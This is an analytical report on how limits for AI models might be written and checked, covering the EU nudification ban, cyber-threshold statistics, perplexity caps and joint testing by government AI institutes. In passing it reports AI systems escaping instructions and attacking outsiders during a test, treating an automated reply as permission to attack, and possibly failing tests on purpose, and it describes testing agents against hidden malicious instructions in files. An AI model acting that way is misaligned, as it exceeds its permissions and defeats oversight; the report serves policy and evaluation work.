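A banned use is something nobody may do with AI, however capable the system. The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. They include some forms of social scoring, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Even a ban can have exceptions. The Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but a court or independent authority can authorise it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim.

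A capability threshold applies to the model before anyone has misused it. Examples include OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber ability and the NSA's classified level.

A reserved decision is one that a person must make, even if a machine might make it well. The usual example is the use of force. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials met in New York and called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that co-sponsored the meeting.

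Institutes are best equipped to test capability thresholds, because they can run the model and measure what it does. For a banned use, the tester also has to examine the product built on the model and how people use it. Whether people actually make a reserved decision depends mostly on the organisation using the AI. An army could require officers to approve each recommendation, but if they approve every one automatically, the software is still making the decision. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack, so an approval step alone proves little. A better test would be to put wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many the officers reject.

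### Absolute limits or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for absolute limits is that, without them, a company would weigh the risks itself just before a launch, when it knows roughly what a delay will cost but the possible harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. If the company judges each release separately, each may look only slightly riskier than the last, until the company accepts a danger that nobody would have accepted at the start. A limit agreed earlier removes some of the temptation to launch anyway, and it protects careful companies if their rivals must obey it too.

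The argument for non-negotiable limits is strongest where nobody can repair the damage. A court can order compensation for a biased loan decision, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model and no one can undo a pandemic. The argument is also strong for a few harms that no benefit to a customer could justify, such as making sexual images of a child.

The main argument for weighing each release individually is that most dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can find a flaw in hospital software helps attackers exploit it and helps the hospital fix it. A flat ban on models with strong cyber skills might have prevented the British government's own pilot projects to find software flaws. A threshold also relies on a test score, which is only a rough guide to harm, so it will rule out some models that are safe in practice and allow some that are not.

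These arguments fit different kinds of limit, so they conflict less than they appear to. An absolute ban suits a use with no legitimate purpose. For an ability that helps both attackers and defenders, it seems better to fix the threshold at which extra duties begin and leave room for judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer could not argue for an exemption from the threshold, but it could show that it had met the conditions for release.

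In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had called the debate, recommended the "Warnock approach", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In 1984 the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment and embryo research proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made that limit law in 1990.

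People who disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos could still agree on whether an embryo had passed Warnock's 14-day limit. The number was partly a matter of choice, although it roughly matches a visible stage of development. AI has no measure as simple as counting days, so anyone who wants an equally clear limit also has to develop a way to measure it.

### Seven steps for writing a limit

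A limit that testers can check needs an answer to each of these points:

1. Name the harm. "Misuse" is too vague, because it gives testers no way to tell a relevant test from an irrelevant one.
2. Choose a measurable sign of the harm, ideally one that appears before anybody gets hurt.
3. Set a level, with a margin. Tests often understate what a model can do, so the level should be lower than the point of real danger.
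4. Fix the test, including the version of the model, the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on.
5. State what follows if a model reaches the level.
6. Name who decides, and how quickly.
7. Say whether exceptions exist, and who can grant them.

The margin is easy to leave out and probably causes the most argument, because it blocks or burdens some models that would have done no harm. But a limit without a margin works only if the test is perfect.

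### The European ban on "nudification" apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude or sexual image. The EU's ban on such apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, added the ban to the AI Act.

Legislators were clear about the harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban, which covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and, in a separate clause, child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women", and called the measure an outright ban.

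The ban applies only under certain conditions. A provider breaks the rule if making such images is the purpose of its system. It also breaks the rule if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical change, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This second test can cover a general chatbot such as Grok, whose makers never advertised it as a nudification tool. An organisation that merely uses an AI system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the banned material.

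The word "reproducible" gives testers something to measure, because they can ask the system for banned images repeatedly and count how many it produces. But the law requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images without setting a maximum failure rate, so a court may have to decide whether one failure in a hundred is reliable enough, or one in a million.

An institute could help by working out what testing would show that a system meets a given standard. If the authorities wanted to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 requests, the system would have to get through about 3,000 requests without a failure. A system that failed once in 1,000 requests would do that only 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000). Image generators answer in seconds, so 3,000 requests would take little time. The requests would have to include the tricks that real users share with each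 other, or the test wouldn't show how the system responds to determined users.

Testers could use photographs of adult volunteers, as long as the system could not tell that they had agreed. The clause on children is much harder to test directly, because making the material is a crime in most countries. Without special legal permission, testers could check only whether the system refuses the request.

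The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A small firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which might not deter a profitable site. The law also does not cover editing that leaves a person no more exposed than before, and it allows certain defences under national law for material involving children.

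Enforcement started slowly. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. In Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, much of the enforcement falls to an AI office that was then five months old.

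One afternoon is too short to judge a law by, but it shows that careful wording can't make up for an authority that is slow to act or can't reach the operator. Testing those nine sites further would add nothing, since everyone already knows what they do.

### A cyber threshold, with numbers

For a capability threshold, the uncertainty is usually in the test. For example, a rule might forbid the release of any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company's network. A model that fails all ten attempts in testing might still be able to complete the attack.

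It may still be able to complete the attack. If its true success rate is 20%, it fails any one attempt with a probability of 0.8. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%, so roughly one such model in nine would pass as harmless. With thirty attempts the chance falls to 0.8 to the power 30, about 0.1%. Lower success rates are harder to catch:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | In 30 attempts | In 60 attempts |
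|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |

To keep the chance of seeing no successes to 5% or less, testers need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, where p is the success rate they want to detect. That means 14 attempts for a rate of 20%, 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%.

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. At a 20% success rate, an attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real defenders might notice the early failures, which would lower that figure, but many organisations would not.

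A rule triggered by a single success is simple to apply, but luck can decide the result. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would trigger the rule in about 26% of tests with thirty attempts, so two equally capable models could easily get different verdicts. Legislators might prefer to set a maximum success rate instead, such as 50%.

Ten attempts are far too few for that. Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones, 3 out of 10, is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the true rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. With 9 successes in 30 attempts, the range narrows to about 15% to 49%, and with 30 in 100, to about 21% to 40%.

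The rule therefore has to specify which figure counts. If it uses the observed rate of 30%, the model is below the 50% limit in all three cases. If it uses the upper end of the range, the model fails after ten attempts and barely passes after thirty. The upper end seems the better choice because uncertainty then counts against the developer, who has a reason to give testers more time.

Testers can afford extra attempts, since thirty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to about $5,000, and many of them could run at once. But more attempts reduce only the error that comes from chance. If every run has too small a token budget, the task is impossible, or the model is failing on purpose, a hundred failures are no more informative than ten. The margin has to cover those errors, and the arithmetic doesn't show how large it should be.

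The imaginary rule's bigger fault is that it doesn't account for safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy every time with its cyber filters off, so the rule would have kept the model from everyone, including people who wanted to repair their own networks.

A more usable version would define the harm as a model enabling a criminal with little skill to take over a defended company network. A model would reach the limit if it succeeded at least once in thirty attempts on a range like Zero Energy, with safeguards off, a generous token budget and a check of the transcripts for cheating. To leave a safety margin, the range could be somewhat easier than the networks the government most wants to protect. A model that reached the limit could not go on general release until its safeguards had withstood attacks by a team of experts for a set number of hours. A regulator would have to rule within,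 say, two weeks of the institute's report. Only vetted defenders could have the model earlier. The developer of an open-weight model would have to meet a much stricter condition or keep the weights private.

People may still disagree about the hours, the budget and the difficulty of the range in this version, but they can argue about them before they know which company's product the limit will affect.

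### The Seoul commitments and the call for red lines

Sixteen AI developers accepted the idea of thresholds in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The first group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. The signatories promised to define the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would measure it. If they could not keep a model's risks below those levels, they would not develop or release it.

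The twenty signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and about a dozen did so by around then. The commitments were voluntary, so the rest faced no penalty, and each company could choose its own thresholds and revise them later. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable commercially, but it makes the limit depend on the least careful competitor.

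In practice, the thresholds have worked more as triggers for extra safeguards than as stopping points. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with filters despite its "Critical" rating. The Seoul wording allows this because a risk counts as intolerable only if the developer has not adequately reduced it. But the developer also judges what is adequate, so the sixth step, naming who decides, is left to the party with the most to gain.

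The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, urged governments to build on the companies' voluntary commitments and agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It lists dangers such as engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and mass unemployment, but proposes no measurement or level for any of them. The omission was probably deliberate, since a short text attracts more signatures, but it left governments little more than a year to define those measurements and levels, which is the hardest part.

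### Burnham's "line in the sand"

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham stated the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants the G20 to adopt it in a "Manchester Compact", alongside his four guardrails for developers and governments. The Straits Times reported that the G20 leaders would not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, nearly a year after the deadline in the red lines call, and that Burnham accepted the world could not wait that long to act.

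The principle has so far reached only the first step towards a limit that testers could check. Burnham named the harm, AI that improves itself without human direction and in ways people can't be sure of controlling, but he did not say how to measure control. Taken literally, "always" would also make the principle so strict that AISI itself would have breached it in July, when agents in its test escaped their instructions and were outside anybody's control for a few days.

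That institute is responsible for the next steps. The Prime Minister's Office said it would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute could start with quantities it already knows something about, such as how often a monitor catches an agent that breaks its rules and how quickly staff can stop it. In July the alert came three days late, but the response would still have met a standard that measured only the time from alert to shutdown.

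### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that would use a much more specific shared metric, perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

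To calculate perplexity, researchers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results, which gives the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

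Under the plan, each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), who reports this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

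One advantage of basing a limit on perplexity is that companies can measure it before they finish or release a model, so the limit could cover systems they use only internally. Perplexity has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Because no model predicts text perfectly, perplexity can still distinguish between models that all finish the same cyber range.

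Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that companies must avoid self-improving AI without human oversight. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises these drawbacks with figures.

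Loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. This is strong evidence against limits on loss, because loss ranks these two models in the wrong order and setting the limit at a different level would not correct that.

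Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

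*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 600. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other splits it into 400, its average loss is 1.5 and its perplexity is 4.5, so it wrongly looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this distortion, and an institute with access to the models could test them on its own secret text so that nobody could train on it. Neither step would stop a company from deliberately making its loss look worse.

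To estimate how much a cap would slow progress, Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity. It found that they improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would surely put more effort into everything else, so the estimate is best read as the most a cap could slow progress.

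Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI does, how well staff oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the harm that speed limits are meant to prevent in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which is AI fully taking over its own improvement. They are also harder to verify from outside, since only the company can see whether people or AI did the research.

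Perplexity therefore seems more useful as a trigger for outside testing than as a limit. If the perplexity of a company's next model fell to an agreed level, the company would have to let outside testers measure ability and control directly before it continued. A company could still disguise its model's perplexity to avoid testing, so the rule would need a second trigger, such as the total computing power used across all stages of training.

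### Setting limits or measuring against them

Institutes know better than anyone where the measurements fail, so there is good reason to involve them in writing limits. If a parliament had set a limit of ten attempts and 2.5 million tokens without asking AISI, many dangerous models could have passed.

How much risk to accept is a political question. Choosing between a 5% and a 0.1% chance of missing a dangerous model means deciding how many useful products to delay, and testers have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else. The Commons committee took the same view, and OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

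An institute that set its own limits would also have an incentive to choose levels that its existing tests measure well, or to avoid levels that would bring it into conflict with the companies that give it access. If it only measures, it can report an unwelcome result without also having to defend the limit. Ministers may be tempted to use the institute's technical advice to hide a political choice.

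It seems most sensible for the institute to propose the sign and the test, and to tell ministers how often each possible level would wrongly clear or wrongly stop a model. Ministers or Parliament would choose the level and publish their reasons, and a regulator would apply it. The institute would also need the right to say publicly that a test no longer measures the harm. A limit tied to a range like Zero Energy, which the newest models already complete, would have to change within months.

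## Whether institutes can test and set limits together

Governments that want a common limit on AI models first need to measure models in the same way. If testers in two countries get different scores for the same model, one government may block it while the other allows it, and the developer will cite the result it prefers. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on this problem since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

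### What the network is and what it can decide

The US government hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 and became the network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The network built on a statement of intent that governments had released at the Seoul summit that May. For the meeting, the EU's AI Office and the UK prepared a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The European Commission lists reproducibility among the statement's six main points, meaning that others should be able to repeat an assessment and get the same result.

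The network publishes guidance and organises joint tests. Its guidance binds neither developers nor its members, and a member that wants to test an unreleased model still has to get it from the developer. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but only under European law.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus on measurement to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American centre had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, and can probably support a network about measurement more easily than one about safety.

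### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points of agreement. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so others can repeat them, check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, report each test separately, and consider different languages and cultures.

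Few scientists would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are harder:

- whether a test needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what testers should put first when money and time are short
- which details they should publish and which they should withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, and not just the model

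The disagreement over risk models matters most for setting common limits. A government can't use a score to decide when to act unless someone has explained what harm becomes likely at that score.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests marked by a program or another model. Its advice includes that testers should improve their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the rest, which they should not have looked at. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the questions and overstate what the model can do. Testers should also record which company hosted the model, because the same model can give materially different results on different hosts.

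The document leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also mostly leaves out agents, so it covers question sets but few of the tests whose results have alarmed governments in 2026. The members started with question sets because they wrote the document for new private testers, who will probably run automated tests first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

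Three institutes also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about what to disclose. France's advised testers with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

### The joint tests so far

Members have tested models together in groups and in pairs:

| Published | Who took part | Models | Subject |
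|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and languages |
| November 2024 | US and UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Several abilities, and safeguards |
| December 2024 | US and UK | OpenAI o1 | Pre-deployment test |
| June 2025 | All members except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | All members except the US | Unnamed models | Agents: fraud, leaks and hacking |
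| July 2026 | US and UK | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot exercise in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests were probably too easy for the model, but the testers mainly wanted to compare methods.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on a set of school mathematics problems the British team got a score of 94.8% and the American team 96.4%, each with a margin of about half a point. Singapore got 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules to extract the final answer from the text. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

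If a treaty had set a limit at 90% on this test, Singapore would have cleared the model and the other two would have stopped it, all because of a few lines of code.

A second difference came from how the teams instructed the model, not from a mistake. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had given it basic instructions. Either approach is reasonable, but if the limit had been 80, the model would again have been above it in one country's test and below it in another's.

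To reproduce a test abroad, testers need the questions and the exact prompts, answer limits, marking rules and model version. The pilot also supports running a test separately before comparing results, because if all three teams had copied Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on a score about six points too low.

### Safeguards in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which Singapore led. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking, and people fluent in each language judged the answers. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, but on privacy they were weaker in English.

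The testers also had a language model mark the answers. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful content, and the language model had marked the answer as acceptable because of the warning.

Translation could change what a question tested. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright safeguards under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. A common question set would need a local version for each country, and each version would make the scores a little harder to compare.

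The results have reached the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise in its advice on testing for weapons and cyber risks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

### The agent exercise

The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the part on hacking.

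For the fraud and leaks part, the testers collected 156 tasks per language, mostly from public sets. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some tasks were plainly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

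Members translated the tasks and simulated tools into eight languages, which was harder than translating questions because a name changed in the task also had to change in the code. Singapore ran the main tests. Native speakers in the participating institutes then marked each agent's actions step by step. France also tried a different model and marking prompt, and South Korea varied the size of the models.

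One agent passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the other passed 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task either by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

The Canadian team found that this could also make an agent look safer than it was. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that relied on the Farsi score could therefore overestimate how safe the next model will be.

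Automatic marking was even less reliable for agents than for answers. Depending on the language, one marking model disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the marking models treated the request as harmless. These errors are still too large for institutes to replace human markers in each country with one shared program.

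In the hacking tests, British, European and Australian testers gave two open-weight models 40 hard challenges from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The US did not take part, but the testers used the American centre's version of Cybench. At one setting, the models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the easier challenges, but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the hard ones. The choice of challenges affected the scores far more than any setting the testers changed, so governments would need to agree on the challenges before setting a common limit.

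Some of the challenges were faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Countries that share a test also share its faults, and each may take the other's matching result as confirmation.

Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped the two models, though Seah and colleagues warned that results might differ for stronger models. A year later, the UK institute found that newer models solved many more tasks with larger budgets. A treaty that fixed the token budget for tests would therefore have needed an amendment within a year.

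The report on the exercise also contradicts itself. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse when the testers raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, and Model F was unaffected. The summary reverses these results. The slip is small, but anyone choosing settings for a shared test would have to check the data.

### Work between two countries

Pairs of countries can go further than the network because fewer governments and companies have to agree. The British and American agreement of April 2024 led to the pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, while none of the network's three exercises was a pre-release test. The agreement also covered research and staff exchanges.

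Institutes that tested a model jointly did not always run the same tests. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing the work let them cover more subjects in the time available, but where only one institute had run a test, the other could not check its scores.

UK AISI and CAISI combined their work more closely when they assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. The assessment included UK AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, and a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and the older GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes called the results preliminary because the model's hosting limited which tests they could run. Six days earlier, CAISI had published an ExploitBench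 score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The difference between GLM-5.2's two scores may be due to chance or a change in method. It doesn't affect the ranking, but it could matter if a legal limit fell between them.

The two institutes published no joint model evaluation between December 2024 and July 2026, according to their own lists of updates. The American centre assessed several Chinese models alone in that period, including Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institutes continued to cooperate on methods and wrote a joint paper on analysing the logs of AI agents.

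The UK's newer agreements seem more modest. The 25 May 2026 agreement with Australia covers research findings and good practice. UK AISI also lists a 30 June joint statement with Germany on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. The institute mentions access to models only in its summary of the American agreement. That makes sense, because the companies whose unreleased models the UK most wants to see are American.

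### What institutes can share

Institutes can share testing methods most easily. The UK and Singapore have published their testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, for anyone to use. Findings about a released model are nearly as easy to share. Access to an unreleased model is the hardest to share, because the developer has to agree and its government may object, as the White House did in September.

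Some material is too dangerous to publish. In its paper for the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive weapons and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. This rule seems sensible for publication, but it does not settle whether ten members should share such material privately, when each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

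Classification is a bigger obstacle. The NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so a foreign institute without access to it can't check whether a model falls below the threshold. Even if the NSA shared its verdict, an ally would have to take it on trust.

Two institutes could get around some of this secrecy by each running its own private test on the same model and sharing only the results. The British and American institutes' separate estimates of GLM-5.2's lag suggest this can work.

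Separate tests also catch more mistakes. If each of two institutes had a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both used the same faulty task, the second test would catch almost nothing that the first had missed. Institutes therefore have good reason to share their methods but keep some test questions private.

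### Useful cooperation or a talking shop

Supporters think the network saves effort and gives smaller countries a voice. In *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the founding meeting, where delegates pledged $11 million for research on protection against deepfakes and fraud. The language exercise is the best evidence for this view. No single institute could easily have found markers fluent in Telugu, Farsi, Kiswahili and Korean. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, a gap that a developer testing only in English would have missed. Kenya has no frontier developer and would have little chance of getting such results by itself.

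Within days of the network's founding meeting, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether the UK's reluctance to compel testing and the uncertain future of the American institute would hold back cooperation. Later events partly support this concern. The US, the network's first chair, took no part in the two exercises of 2025, and the network took 20 months to produce its first guidance document.

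The sceptics' strongest evidence is that NIST still lists resisting foreign regulation of American technology among the American centre's tasks. In its February 2026 account of the network's work, NIST wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". A shared limit on what models may do could easily become foreign regulation of American companies, so the centre could hardly help write one without violating its instructions.

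These instructions don't prevent the centre from working on measurement, and may even encourage it, because American companies have less to adapt to if American methods become the international standard. The centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's guidance builds on a NIST draft.

Methods the network agrees on can still end up in regulation. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network and also enforces the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for developers already requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and the AI Office could use the network's guidance to judge whether a company's tests are good enough. Calling the network a "talking shop" therefore seems too harsh given its technical work, but fair when it comes to limits, on which it has produced nothing so far.

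### China

China is not a member of the network. Its closest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, not a single government laboratory like the UK's institute.

Chinese membership would be awkward for both sides, because part of the American centre's job is to look for backdoors in rivals' models. The network's members can study many Chinese models without China's help, because they are open-weight. But they can't see how Chinese companies test their models before release, or what goes wrong inside the companies.

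The US and China are dealing with each other directly instead. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

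The incident channel may be more useful than the broader promises. When the UK institute's agents attacked outsiders in July, nobody at the institute noticed for three days. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick message through the channel could prevent a dangerous response without either country having to reveal how its models work.

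The two governments would still need to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. They could start from the definition of a control incident in the American agencies' October guidance. Technical staff would also have to help establish whether an AI agent had acted on its own, since a government could order an attack and then blame the agent for it.

### Checking a G20 agreement

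The UK's next opportunity to seek common limits is the compact that Burnham wants from the G20 in 2027. The leaders will meet in Manchester that November, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Burnham has started by approaching companies as well as governments, and spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he announced the plan, according to The Straits Times.

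Only eight of the G20's 21 members, counting the EU, belong to the network, and China, India and Brazil are among those that do not. A G20 compact could therefore cover both of the countries that build the most capable models, but many of its signatories would have no institute in the network to help check it.

Burnham has not explained how the checks would work. For a limit on what a model can do, the joint exercises suggest a procedure like this:

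1. Governments agree on the tasks, token budget, marking rules and number of attempts.
2. An institute in the developer's country and one from another country test the same saved version of the model separately.
3. The two institutes exchange code and logs, and explain any difference in their scores.
4. Both report whether the model reached the limit, and publish everything that would not help an attacker.

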